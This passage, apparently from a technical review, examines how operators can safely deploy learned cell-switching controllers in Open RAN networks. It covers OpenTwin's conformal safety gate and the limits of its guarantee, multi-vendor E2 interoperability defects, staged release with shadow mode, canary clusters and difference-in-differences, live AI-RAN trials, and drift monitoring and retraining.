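In the simulations, the safe region required a load of at most 50% and a signal quality above −12 dB. At −12 dB, the wanted signal is about 16 times weaker than the noise and interference combined, so a state can count as safe even when some users get very poor service.

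The team first measured coverage (unrelated to radio coverage), the share of steps in which the outcome fell within the predicted range. With a budget of 0.10, the target was 0.90. Coverage stayed within four percentage points of the target under normal conditions, but fell to 0.843 when the network drifted and 0.852 with bursty traffic. These two kinds of run had just 27 to 35 decisions each, in which the radius could grow by at most 1.75 percentage points, while the new errors were large enough that it needed to grow by 3.5 to 9.6.

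Harmful approvals were still rare, because at least 69.6% of the misses occurred at steps where the gate had already rejected the proposed action. In longer runs with a budget of 0.05, the worst drift scenario produced 0.0016 harmful approvals per decision.

This caution reduces the energy saved. In a separate set of 210 test pairs with drift, the team compared the gate with an ideal one that was given every outcome in advance. At a budget of 0.30, the loosest setting, OpenTwin admitted 47% of the safe actions and achieved 40% of the possible saving. Of the actions it admitted, 92.3% were safe. The savings were calculated from a power model, not measured. The model assumes that an idle site draws about 780 watts and a sleeping one about 450.

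The gate distinguished between good and bad controllers, admitting 26.5% of the proposals from a safe policy and 1.9% from a policy designed to switch off cells at bad moments. OpenTwin also trained a cell-switching policy inside the twin. This policy earned about the same reward as a hand-tuned rule and broke the limits less often, which is a modest gain for the extra effort.

When the gate rejects every proposal, OpenTwin leaves the network as it is. That is usually safe if the proposal was to switch a cell off, but leaving a cell asleep when traffic is rising could cause an overload. An operator would therefore probably want to exempt wake-up commands from the gate.

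Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) use a different fallback in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*. Their twin picks a compromise when two xApps request different transmit powers. If the twin's recent predictions have been poor, the system instead applies the best setting already observed on the network. In a simulation with a 10 dB error in the twin, this fallback cut the loss relative to the best possible setting from 11.19 to 0.55 on their scale. The method sets no limit on the error rate and assumes the best setting stays roughly the same over time.

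### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee follows from the update rule. At a budget of 0.10, one miss raises the radius by as much as nine hits lower it, so the radius keeps growing if more than 10% of the outcomes are misses. Once it reaches $B$, the largest error that the system records, no more misses are possible. Over $T$ decisions, this gives

$$\frac{\text{misses}}{T}\le \alpha+\frac{B+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

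The bound holds however the network changes, and even if the prediction formula is useless. A useless formula would make the radius so wide that the gate would reject nearly every action. Better predictions mainly increase the savings.

The last term can take a long time to become small. The table gives the time until the bound is within 0.05 of the budget when $B = 100$, which is an error as large as the predicted value.

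| Step size $\gamma$ | Rise in radius after a miss (points) | Decisions needed | At one per second | At one per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 40,020 | 11 hours | 417 days |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 4,020 | 67 minutes | 42 days |
| 5 | 4.5 | 420 | 7 minutes | 4.4 days |

A large step size adjusts the radius sooner after a change but makes it jump around, while a small one leaves it too narrow for a long time. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) addresses this problem by combining several update rules with different speeds. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a model that predicts the next errors from past patterns, which might suit mobile traffic because the traffic follows a daily cycle.

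The bound is almost uninformative for runs of 27 to 35 decisions. With $B = 100$ and a step size of 0.05, its last term is about 57 after 35 decisions, although a miss rate cannot exceed 1. The low rate of harmful approvals in those runs is an experimental result that does not follow from the theorem.

The bound also applies to the miss rate over all decisions, including those where the gate rejected the action and the network stayed unchanged. Suppose the gate makes 1,000 decisions and admits 50 switch-offs, all of which overload a neighbour. If there are no other misses, the miss rate is 5%, within a budget of 10%, even though every admitted action was harmful.

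Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) show the same effect in classification in *Online selective conformal inference*. A classifier with an allowed error rate of 10% may return both classes when it is unsure between two, and that answer is never wrong. All the errors therefore fall among the single-class answers, where the error rate can be far above 10%. The paper's method updates the threshold only on selected cases, which controls the error rate among those cases. A gate built this way would limit the share of admitted actions that are misses. But its threshold would update only on admitted actions, so after a few misses the gate might reject every action and get no new outcomes to correct the threshold.

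In OpenTwin's results, 92.3% of admitted actions were safe, and the other 7.7% would break the operator's limits. In another set of runs with drift, an xApp without a gate broke those limits at 11.1% of steps. The two figures count different things and come from different runs, but they suggest that the remaining risk per admitted action may not be small.

The calculation also leaves out severity. If the cap is 50%, a load of 51% and a load of 100% each count as one harmful approval. Delayed harm may not count at all. The gate scores each action on the measurements that follow it, so if a switch-off at midnight causes an overload at six in the morning, the miss is counted against a later decision.

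Finally, the gate adjusts its radius using outcomes on the live network, so it has to apply some bad actions before the radius reflects them. The guarantee therefore cannot serve as a certificate before deployment. The first few switch-offs may be the riskiest, because the first radius comes from a period before the gate admits anything, and that period probably contains few switch-offs or none. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the threshold comes out too low if cases with large errors are rarer in the calibration data than in later use.

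### Commands that base stations acknowledge but never carry out

The gate works only if the network carries out the commands that the gate admits. ETSI's *TS 104 039* (2024), which defines the messages on the E2 interface, requires a base station to return a failure message if it does not support a command or fails to execute it. In the version of OpenAirInterface that the OpenTwin team tested, every handler for control commands reported success without calling the scheduler or any other function that could carry out the command. An xApp on such a network could record a cell as asleep and count the energy savings while the cell stayed on.

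The team then connected a base station running srsRAN, an independent open-source 5G stack, to the same controller. This required a translation layer because the two sides used different versions of the E2 protocol. The srsRAN scheduler did follow the controller's commands. When an xApp requested a percentage of the 51 resource blocks, the scheduler allocated that share, rounded down to a whole block. The team confirmed this at the scheduler because the acknowledgements were unreliable.

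Together with the radio-hardware tests, this setup exposed seven defects. Each came from an assumption that one program made about the other.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| An optional field never appears | Every xApp that lists the base stations aborts |
| An optional field always appears | The controller crashes and disconnects every base station |
| The receiver knows every function that a base station offers | The software aborts instead of rejecting the unknown function |
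| A base station offers only report types that the software supports | The xApp calls code that does not exist |
| The acknowledgement field has the same format in every version | The command takes effect, but the xApp never receives confirmation |
| A function's number identifies its version | The software reads a version 2 message as version 3 |
| A connected base station never disappears | The controller aborts when one does |

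Five of the seven cannot appear when one vendor supplies both sides, because both are then built on the same assumptions. An operator that tests an xApp with a single vendor's equipment would miss these five.

Some of these differences arise because the specifications do not define the behavior for every case. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for such cases and found 60 in which OpenAirInterface and srsRAN behaved differently. In one, the controller requests measurements only from devices that meet certain conditions, but srsRAN reports on every device it tracks. This is a problem for OpenTwin because it needs correct KPMs to check both its predictions and the effects of its actions.

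Open RAN products have had similar faults. *Interoperability Assessment of Fronthaul and E2 Interfaces for Multi-Vendor Open RAN Systems* (Mehran, Turyagyenda and Kaleshi, 2026) describes a controller that could not read a base station's first message because the two used incompatible versions of the measurement format. After an update fixed this, the base station reported the wrong cell identity, and the controller used a placeholder instead of the real one. A cell-switching xApp given the wrong cell identity might switch off the wrong cell. The vendors fixed these faults during testing, which is a good reason to test each combination of products before release.

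### Radio hardware, scale and cost

The only OpenTwin test with real radio signals used one base station and one commercial modem, connected by cable through a device that weakens the signal by a chosen amount. The operator required a throughput of at least 30 megabits per second. The gate approved reductions in signal strength of up to 30 dB and refused 35 and 40 dB. When the team bypassed the gate to check, throughput fell below the limit at 40 dB but stayed just above it at 35 dB. The gate was therefore right to refuse 40 dB but slightly too cautious in refusing 35 dB. The test involved no neighbouring cells, so it provides little evidence about switching cells off.

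None of the tests used a commercial network. The OpenAirInterface runs had one to three users, and the largest simulation in the fidelity comparison had 16 cells and 16 users. The 60 cells in the Deutsche Telekom area would have hundreds of users whose movements and traffic affect one another.

Checking an action costs almost nothing, at about 7.5 microseconds each. Rebuilding the twin is the expensive part. For four cells and six users, the simulator needed about 123 seconds to simulate eight. The team's cost model has the running time grow with the number of cells to the power 1.19 and the number of users to the power 0.95. For 60 cells and 600 users, the same eight seconds would take

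$$123 \times \left(\frac{60}{4}\right)^{1.19} \times \left(\frac{600}{6}\right)^{0.95} \approx 245{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 68 hours. This is a rough extrapolation, because the team fitted the model to networks of up to 32 cells and 64 users. A faster simulator or a separate twin for each small group of cells would reduce the time, but separate twins could miss overloads that spread from one group to the next. At 68 hours per run, the network would have changed again before the twin was ready.

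## Staged release into the live network

A cell-switching component that has passed its tests in the digital twin has not yet controlled a real cell. Operators can hand over control in steps, starting with shadow mode, then proposals that an engineer approves, then a canary release on a few clusters of cells, and finally the rest of the network. Each step puts more users at risk, so it should provide evidence that earlier steps could not.

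*The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) describes software for an open-source base station. Engineers can load, validate and warm up a new model before activating it on a live cell, and they can roll it back afterwards. For an rApp, an operator could build a similar sequence on 3GPP's activation and deactivation functions.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the component receives live measurements and records its decisions while the existing rule keeps control of the cells. This can expose input problems that the twin did not reproduce, such as a neighbouring cell's load missing for 4% of quarter-hours or reports arriving six minutes late. Engineers can also time the component on the production controller while other applications are running.

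The log also shows where the component's decisions differ from those of the existing rule. Suppose the component runs on 60 capacity cells for two weeks, which gives 80,640 quarter-hour decisions, and 95% of them match the rule. That figure is less reassuring if both leave every cell on for 16 hours a day, because the 4,032 differences then all fall in the other eight hours, where they make up 15% of decisions.

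Suppose that in 1,000 of these cases the rule switched off a cell that the component would have left on. The network recorded what happened, so engineers can check whether the cell should have stayed on. In the other 3,032 cases, the component would have switched off a cell that the rule left on. Any extra savings would come from these cases, but as with recorded data, there is no outcome to check.

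Shadow mode also breaks the closed loop. If the component decides to switch a cell off at 23:00, the measurements at 23:15 still come from a network with that cell on, so its next decision responds to conditions that the switch-off would have changed. A component that would keep switching the same cell off and on in live operation could look steady in shadow mode. Engineers also have to reset the component's record of each cell to the real state after every decision, or its timers will count from switch-offs that never happened.

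### Proposals that an engineer approves

In the next step, the component proposes switch-offs, an engineer approves or rejects them, and the network carries out the approved ones. This produces the first real outcomes, so engineers can compare the new load on the coverage cell with the twin's prediction.

The approved cases are not a fair sample, however. Suppose the engineer approves 200 of 300 proposals and 196 of those 200 work, a success rate of 98%. If only 80 of the 100 rejected proposals would have worked, the success rate across all 300 is $(196 + 80)/300 = 92\%$. The operator will get a rate closer to 92% when the engineer stops checking. The reasons for the rejections may be more useful than the success rate, because engineers can turn them into safety rules or new twin scenarios.

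Sixty cells produce 5,760 decisions a day, too many for an engineer to keep approving one by one, so the engineer would probably approve a plan for the night or only the changes of state. After several weeks of routine approvals, the engineer may also stop reading the proposals carefully.

*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions* (2026) presents an automated method that first estimates which settings are safe by passively observing the RAN, then gradually widens that safe region through its own interventions. On a 5G testbed, the method needed as little as a tenth of the samples that earlier safe-learning methods did. It uses Gaussian process regression, which usually assumes that similar settings give similar results. That assumption suits gradual changes in capacity better than switching a cell on or off.

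### A canary release on whole clusters

In a canary release, the component controls a few real cells without approval for each action. The operator can now observe closed-loop behavior, including repeated switching, late wake-ups and responses from other applications.

The canary should cover whole clusters of neighbouring sites. Suppose the component controls one site and the operator compares it with the site next door. When the component switches off a capacity cell, some users move to that neighbour. If throughput falls by 2% at the first site and by 3% at the neighbour, the component appears to have improved throughput by 1 percentage point, although both sites got worse. To avoid this, the operator can use handover counts to draw clusters that exchange few users, and exclude cells along the borders from the comparison.

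Each treated cluster also needs a control cluster that keeps the existing rule. Good controls have similar daily load, equipment and growth over the preceding months. The best method is to pair similar clusters and choose at random which of each pair gets the component. If engineers choose, they may prefer quiet areas where little can go wrong, or areas that had an unusually bad month and would have improved anyway.

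The operator can also alternate between the component and the existing rule in the same cluster, assigning nights to each at random but giving both the same number of each weekday. Each period should last at least a full day, since switching off a cell can affect the load hours later. The operator should change methods when every cell is on, so that neither method starts with cells the other has switched off.

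Suppose average throughput in a cluster varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4%. With 28 days on and 28 days off, and independent days, the standard error of the difference is

$$4 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}+\frac{1}{28}} \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

Eight weeks of alternation in one cluster is therefore enough to detect an effect of about 2 points, but not one of half a point. Alternation also misses slow effects, such as customers leaving after months of poor service.

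### Difference-in-differences

With separate treated and control clusters, the usual estimate subtracts the change in the controls from the change in the treated clusters:

$$\hat{\tau} = (\text{change in treated clusters}) - (\text{change in control clusters})$$

Suppose average throughput rises 4% in the treated clusters, from 50 to 52 megabits per second, perhaps because the component wakes cells earlier than the old rule did. In the control clusters, it rises 1%, from 40 to 40.4. The estimated effect is therefore 3 percentage points. Without the component, throughput in the treated clusters would presumably also have risen 1%, to 50.5, so the component added about 1.5 megabits per second.

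This estimate is valid only if the treated clusters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the controls. If students left a university district inside a treated cluster during the canary, lower demand could explain the whole gain. So could a base-station software upgrade made only in the treated clusters. A simple check is to repeat the calculation for earlier months in which nothing changed. If those months show "effects" between −2 and 3 points, a 3-point gain during the canary is weak evidence that the model helped.

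The number of clusters matters more than the number of measurements. Suppose throughput rose by 9%, 5%, 2% and 0% in four treated clusters and changed by 3%, 2%, 0% and −1% in four controls. The averages are again 4% and 1%, but the 95% margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 6 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from −3 to 9 points. As in the twin tests, quarter-hour readings are not independent, so counting them separately would make the margin far too small.

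Average throughput can also rise because service has failed. A phone in a coverage hole reports no throughput, so it drops out of the average, which rises if the lost phones were the slow ones at the edge of the cell. The operator should also compare dropped connections, the number of connected devices and the share of users below the guaranteed throughput, each with its own limit.

A staged release can miss rare events, as the twin tests could. Four clusters over four weeks give 112 cluster-nights, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of missing an event that affects 1% of them.

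### Wider rollout

If the canary stays within its limits, the operator can extend the component to more clusters, for example from 4 to 20 and then to 100. The larger stages bring in rural sites, other vendors' equipment and more rare events. They also place the component in neighbouring clusters, where each instance may rely on the other cluster to take its traffic. This could not happen while every treated cluster was surrounded by control clusters.

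Before each extension, engineers can check whether the twin predicted the results of the last one. If the twin predicted a busy-hour load of 78% on coverage cells and the live value is 88%, the gap of 10 percentage points exceeds a usual error of 6, and it makes sense to find the cause before relying on the twin for the next 80 clusters. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) applies a similar principle to a controller that includes a language model. When the twin and the network diverge too far, the controller takes smaller steps, relies only on live observations and tightens its limits.

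Spreading the release over several days limits the damage from a fault that affects every copy of the model at once, such as a change in the format of the load reports. Even after the rollout, the operator should keep a few clusters on the existing rule as a control group for measuring whether the component still helps a year later.

### Output limits and hand-written rules

The simplest safeguard is a limit on the component's output. For cell switching, the limit could cap the number of sleeping cells per site or block all switch-offs between six and nine in the morning. Lu and colleagues distinguish limits that apply at every step from limits on total violations over a period. For example, a load cap applies at every step, while an operator might tolerate a total of ten minutes of poor service a week.

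When several applications share a network, their requests need to be checked together. Two xApps may each request 60 of a cell's 100 resource blocks, and both requests pass a limit of 70 even though they total 120. *xTRUCE* (2026) places an arbiter in the near-real-time controller that checks proposals against the physical limits and the operator's rules together. It also keeps a verified action as a fallback in case a new one isn't ready in time. The paper proves that the resulting actions are safe in an example with several cells, and experiments with the controller software FlexRIC confirmed that this holds regardless of what the xApps propose. However, the arbiter can enforce only limits that have been specified.

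Basaran and Dressler (2026) use a similar check in VeriRAN, which approves, clips or replaces each action its learned agents propose. On data from a radio simulator, the check eliminated violations of the limits for low-latency services but slightly reduced throughput. A live network would be a harder test, because the check depends on measurements that may be late or wrong.

Operators can also write rules about the order of actions. For example, users must move to another cell before their own cell goes to sleep, but two correct commands can take effect in the wrong order. *VeraRAN* (Hou and Yang, 2026) tested plans that language models wrote for RAN control. Of 177 plans from the larger model in which every command was valid on its own, 51 could still temporarily put the network in an unsafe state because of delays. Fifty of the 51 were among the 81 plans with urgent deadlines, so time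 pressure explains most of the risk in this benchmark.

In 30 simulated handovers, each followed by putting the old cell to sleep, a fixed wait of 60 milliseconds protected users in 23 runs. Waiting for confirmation that the handover had taken effect protected them in all 30. Waiting only for the base station to accept the command also worked in all 30, but only because the sleep command happened to take slightly longer to arrive. In a similar test that moved capacity between slices, waiting only for acceptance worked in none of the 30 runs. The rule for the cell-switching component should therefore require evidence that the devices have moved.

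*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) requires several validators to agree on the most critical decisions, but this takes too long for the near-real-time controller. That controller only compares an action with stored limits and sends anything outside them to the non-real-time controller. A harmful action within the limits goes ahead, and later monitoring can only detect a pattern of such actions. An rApp that decides every 15 minutes has time for the full check, which is a good reason to review switch-offs before they reach the xApp.

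The log should include both the action the component proposed and the one the network carried out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this distinction in its blueprint for xApps and rApps. If a safety rule blocks 30% of proposed switch-offs, service may look excellent while the model is poor. The operator might then loosen the rule because nothing has gone wrong.

### Rollback and fallback

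Safety rules will miss some failures, so the operator also needs a way to withdraw the component quickly. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when behaviour becomes unsafe. For cell switching, the simpler controller could be the existing rule, or one that leaves every cell on. The paper also separates predicting the result of an action from deciding whether to allow it. A twin only predicts results, so the operator still has to define when the simpler controller takes over.

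Automatic rollback needs a threshold that normal fluctuations rarely cross. Suppose the share of users with poor throughput exceeds the threshold in 2% of quarter-hours even under the existing rule. With four clusters and 96 quarter-hours a day, the system would make about eight unnecessary rollbacks a day. Requiring three bad quarter-hours in a row would prevent most of them but would leave users with poor service for another half hour when the fault is real.

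Equipment alarms can reveal a fault sooner than performance counters. Mitchell (2026), in *Optus trials Nokia automation to restore mobile coverage*, reports that monitoring based on performance counters can take 15 minutes or longer to detect an outage. Optus says its new system can identify and address an outage within minutes, and sometimes seconds, because it also uses equipment alarms and changes in cell status. A rollback mechanism for cell switching could similarly use alarms to detect immediate danger, such as a failed neighbouring site, and slower counters to detect a gradual decline in service.

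The order of the rollback matters too. If the operator just reloads an earlier model, sleeping cells stay asleep until that model decides to wake them. A safer sequence is:

1. Block new commands from the component and delete its A1 policies.
2. Wake all the capacity cells that it switched off.
3. Confirm from the cells' actual state that they are on.
4. Give control to the existing rule.

Before each action, the system should also check that it can still undo the change, that the command has not expired and that the data are recent. Expiry is especially useful for cell switching because a plan that was safe at 2 a.m. may be dangerous at 7 a.m. A controller that loses contact with the rApp should not keep following such a plan. *Agentic AI-RAN* describes a system that continues with the last validated plan when its language model is unavailable, which is reasonable for a short interruption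 but riskier when traffic is rising.

The fallback has to work when the operator needs it. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* always keeps the conventional software in the control path, so it does not have to restart that software after a failure. An operator could likewise keep the old switching rule running in shadow mode. The clusters that still use the rule provide a regular test of whether its thresholds suit current traffic.

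### Live trials in 2025 and 2026

Operators have started running learned components on commercial networks, mostly for link adaptation rather than cell switching. Around 15 Ericsson customers had live deployments or trials in September 2026, according to *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* (Tomás, 2026).

Ericsson (2026) announced the results of its Optus trial jointly with the operator. Telecompetitor's *Ericsson Holds Successful Test of AI-Native Link Adaptation* covers a test with Bell Canada, and TelecomTV's *T-Mobile 5G-Advanced network achieves world first with Ericsson AI-RAN innovation* covers a larger trial in the United States. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and KDDI complete AI-driven uplink optimization trial* describes an rApp in Japan, and Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial* reports on a test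 in Madrid. The table also includes Optus's trial with Nokia, which automated the response to site outages.

| Operator and supplier | What they switched on | Where | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Canada, Ericsson | Link adaptation | Field tests in 2025 | Up to 20% more download throughput and up to 10% better spectral efficiency |
| Optus, Ericsson | Link adaptation | One site | Over 20% more cell throughput in medium to poor radio conditions |
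| T-Mobile, Ericsson | Scheduler with link adaptation | Large-scale trials on live traffic | Up to 15% more download throughput and nearly 10% better spectral efficiency |
| KDDI, Ericsson | rApp that reduces uplink interference | About 1,500 5G and 1,300 4G cells, early 2026 | Better throughput, spectral efficiency and signal quality |
| Orange Spain, Ericsson | Link adaptation | Live 5G network in Madrid, July 2026 | Better 5G performance on existing equipment |
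| Optus, Nokia | Automatic coverage compensation | Sydney and Brisbane, during planned site outages | Up to 47% of lost coverage area and 50% of affected connections restored |

The T-Mobile result is probably the most informative for staged release. TelecomTV reports that the gains in spectral efficiency (bits per second carried in each hertz of spectrum) over older rule-based methods at scale matched those in earlier tests in limited areas. Gains that hold across a larger area are less likely to come from a favourable choice of site.

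The Optus gain from link adaptation is harder to interpret because the announcement does not explain how the companies measured it and mentions neither control sites nor a test in a digital twin. The figure also covers only medium to poor radio conditions. If those conditions occur 30% of the time and nothing improves in the other 70%, the average gain is about 6%, and the increase in total data is smaller because throughput in those conditions was already low. Optus plans to extend the feature gradually during the second half of 2026. In the Bell Canada case, Telecompetitor notes that the press release gave no details about the tests.

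Optus and Nokia ran their trial during planned outages. This is a useful way to test the response to a rare failure, because engineers know when the site will go down. An operator could test a cell-switching component the same way, by checking during scheduled maintenance whether it wakes the right capacity cells.

In the United States, AT&T and Verizon report gains in throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage from learned RAN features (Tomás, 2026, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*). AT&T and Ericsson also demonstrated link adaptation on general-purpose Intel hardware. Converge Digest's *AT&T, Ericsson Demo AI-Driven Link Adaptation on Intel Xeon 6* reports throughput gains of up to 20%. The demonstration used AT&T's frequency bands and propagation characteristics, which made it more realistic, but it is weaker evidence than a trial with customers' traffic.

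Nokia's platform is at an earlier stage at Orange, which is preparing for a live test in September 2026, according to *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing* (Blackman, 2026). *Elisa and Deutsche Telekom Partner with Nokia and NVIDIA on AI-RAN* (Baburajan, 2026) reports a 15% faster 5G uplink and plans for commercial use in 2027. In *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026), SK Telecom calls expanding across equipment from several vendors a remaining challenge.

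According to TeckNexus, Vodafone plans to own a platform for rApps and to offer validation and monitoring as services. A test in a twin or simulator is much more convincing when the operator publishes the prediction alongside the live result, but the table has no such comparison for any of the gains. Link adaptation is easier to test live than cell switching, because a base station can change methods quickly without closing a cell or sending its users elsewhere.

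## Monitoring, retraining and retesting after release

A component that passes every stage of its release can still become unsafe later, because operators keep changing their networks. *A First Look at Operational RAN Updates* (Boiano, Chukhno et al., 2026) tracked about 520,000 carriers in Orange's French network from late 2020 to the end of 2024. On average, a new 4G carrier opened every 18 minutes and a new 5G carrier every 54 minutes. About 86% of the new carriers were at existing sites, where they can draw traffic away from the cells already there.

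### What to monitor

An operator can monitor the component's inputs, its prediction errors, its actions and the effect on users.

| Signal | What to check for cell switching | Earliest warning | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing reports, sudden jumps, loads outside the range in the training data | At the next report, before the component acts | The same loads leading to a different result |
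| Prediction error | Forecast load against measured load | One quarter-hour later | Anything that the forecast does not cover |
| Actions | Switch-offs per night, reversals, actions that safety rules block | The same night | A normal number of switch-offs at the wrong cells |
| Effect on users | Dropped connections, share of users below the guaranteed throughput | After users have had poor service | Small or slow effects |

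A software update might make base stations leave voice traffic out of the load counter, so that a coverage cell at 70% load reports 55%. An input check can catch the sudden drop at the first report. The prediction error also jumps, but it soon returns to normal because the model forecasts from recent loads and its forecasts come to match the faulty counter. The number of switch-offs rises that night. Users are affected last, when a coverage cell that seemed to have room fills up.

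Some prediction errors take much longer to measure. *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) studied models that forecast traffic, dropped calls and other measurements 180 days ahead at a large US operator. That gives the operator time to add capacity, but the error of each forecast can't be measured until the 180 days have passed.

A controller's effect is hard to judge after rollout unless some similar clusters keep the existing rule as a control group. Suppose a group of sites used 72 kilowatt-hours a night when the component went live, compared with 80 under the existing rule, and uses 78 a year later. Only a comparison with the control clusters can show whether the component has become less effective. If their use has risen from 80 to 87, traffic growth probably explains the increase, and the component still saves about 10%. If their use is still 80, the saving has shrunk to 2.5%.

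### Changes in traffic, in the network and in how they relate

*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) distinguishes drift in a model's inputs from drift in the relation between the inputs and the correct output. Both kinds can occur at once. For cell switching, the inputs are mainly loads, and the correct output is whether the capacity cell must stay on. A new configuration or software version can cause either kind of drift, so engineers need to find the cause before choosing a response.

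| What changed | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | A three-day festival fills the cells around a park | Keep the capacity cells on and wait |
| Configuration | Engineers open a new 5G carrier at an existing site | Recalibrate the twin, then check whether the model needs retraining |
| Software | The load counter starts to leave out voice traffic | Withdraw the component until the counter is correct |
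| Relation between load and service | Many households replace their fixed line with a 5G router | Retrain on recent outcomes and correct the twin |

The last case is the hardest to detect. Suppose a capacity cell uses 12 resource blocks and overlaps a coverage cell that uses 20 of its 50. At release, each block of traffic moved to the coverage cell needed one block there, so switching off the capacity cell raised the coverage cell's load to $(20 + 12)/50 = 64\%$. The new routers work much better on the capacity cell than on the coverage cell, so each moved block now needs two, and the load after a switch-off is $(20 + 24)/50 = 88\%$. The loads before the switch-off are the same as they were at release, so a check on the inputs would not detect the change.

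Configuration changes can make traffic forecasts much less accurate. Boiano and colleagues trained six types of model on three months of traffic from individual carriers, then measured their accuracy before and after a new carrier opened at the same site. The percentage error rose by an average of 41% after a 4G addition and 27% after a 5G addition. All six types got worse, so a better architecture alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

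These figures do not apply to every cell, because the test used 1,800 carriers whose traffic had dropped markedly after the change. Part of the increase also occurs because percentage errors grow when traffic falls. Still, new carriers significantly changed the traffic on more than 20,000 existing 4G carriers.

A small share of the inputs can cause most of a model's errors. In *RANPilot*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a cell to a small 5G testbed with commercial phones. Most of the measurements still resembled the training data of a model that predicts throughput, but about 8% did not, and for those the model's error rose above 10 megabits per second. An input monitor that tracks only averages could easily miss such a change. A fault detector on the same testbed fell to 30% accuracy in one layout and 50% in another, where it often mistook ordinary interference from the new cell for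 illegal transmissions.

### Retraining step by step

Retraining repeats most of the original lifecycle:

1. A schedule or an alarm triggers it.
2. Engineers select the data.
3. The training function produces a new version.
4. Engineers compare this version with the one in service, on weeks that neither used in training.
5. The new version goes through the twin tests.
6. The operator releases it in stages.
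7. Engineers record what they released and how they tested it.

*Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023) calls retraining on a fixed schedule "blind" and retraining after a drift alarm "informed". *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared informed retraining with monthly retraining for an industrial partner's capacity forecasts. Informed retraining gave similar accuracy in most cases and required fewer retraining runs.

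Retraining on a fixed schedule can also make a model worse. Liu and colleagues retrained their models every week on the latest 14 days of data. The error was 40% lower than without retraining for traffic volume, but 48% higher for the rate of dropped calls. Dropped calls come in bursts, so two weeks of data may be a poor guide to what follows. An operator that chose its schedule from traffic forecasts alone would not have noticed the higher error for dropped calls.

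Informed retraining needs a rule for which alarms to act on. *ADORN* (Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to find one. Its reward treats a forecast error above 25% as drift. At an error of 35%, retraining gains 80 points and doing nothing loses 100. At 15%, retraining loses 70 points and doing nothing gains 30. In tests with eight traffic patterns, a policy that always retrained did so eight times per episode, while the learned policy eventually retrained only one to three times. But the learned policy chooses using the mean and variance of the traffic, so it could not react to the 5G routers in the example above, which leave the loads unchanged.

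Gani, Dhruv and colleagues (2025), in an O-RAN demonstration also titled *Demo*, base the response on how the error grows. If it rises steadily, their system swaps in a stored model, which takes about half a second. If it jumps, the system retrains. Retraining after a jump seems risky for cell switching, where the cause could be a festival or a broken counter. Training on data from either would teach the model something false, so an engineer should check the cause first.

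The choice of training data matters as much as the timing of retraining. Engineers can use the full history or a sliding window of recent weeks. Older data can be more useful than recent data if traffic returns to an earlier pattern after a sudden change, as it did in the US data after the 2020 lockdown. The LEAF method instead discards part of the old training set and adds examples from the conditions with the largest errors. For traffic volume, LEAF cut the error by 33% with 28 retraining runs, while monthly retraining cut it by 30% with 39 runs.

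A cell-switching component also affects its own training data. If it switches a cell off every night for three months, the log for that period contains no night-time load for that cell. Only data from the clusters that still follow the existing rule can partly make up for this.

*AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026) notes that 3GPP's management functions support version management. However, a version number and a model file are not enough to reconstruct a test. The record should also identify the training data, the decision threshold, the surrounding software, the twin's last calibration and the scenarios the version passed. Engineers need these details when they roll back, because the previous version passed its tests on an earlier state of the network. If the operator has rebuilt half the sites since then, the existing rule may be a safer fallback than last year's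 model.

### Why a retrained model needs its own tests

A retrained model can take the same inputs as its predecessor, return the same kind of output and pass every interface test, yet make quite different decisions. Two versions that are each 97% accurate can disagree on up to 6% of decisions if they err on different ones. For 60 capacity cells with a decision every quarter-hour, that could be almost 350 decisions a day. Some of these may switch off two overlapping cells at the same time, which the old version never did. The old version's clean runs in the twin therefore provide no evidence about that combination.

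With continual learning, the model keeps updating in small steps while in service. The campaign of 300 simulated nights described earlier takes 100 days at real-time speed. If the model updates every night, then by the time the results arrive, the network would be running a version about 100 updates newer than the one that passed.

Continual learning can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier knowledge as it learns from new data (*Exploiting Age of Information in Network Digital Twins*, 2025). A cell-switching model that passed a test with summer crowds at a lake might fail the same test in March, after a winter of updates on data without crowds. Engineers would discover this before summer only if they kept the old scenario and ran it again.

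Researchers have several ways to limit forgetting, but none of them removes the need for retesting:

- Subudhi and colleagues keep separate models for different traffic patterns and retrain only the one that matches current conditions. Each model then needs its own tests, as does the rule that selects among them.
- Yu and colleagues had the opposite problem in the model that generates their training data. Repeated tuning on all stored configurations made it fit old ones too closely and adapt poorly to new ones. They therefore reduce a configuration's weight to $1/n$ after using it $n$ times. Weights that fell faster caused forgetting.
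- *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) makes gradual updates while the error is stable and aggressive ones after it detects drift. The largest changes to the model therefore come when there is the least data about the new conditions.

Another approach leaves the model alone and corrects its output. Sengendo, Bettouche and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting*, add a correction based on recent errors:

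$$u_t = K_p\,e_t + K_i\sum_{s\le t} e_s + K_d\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

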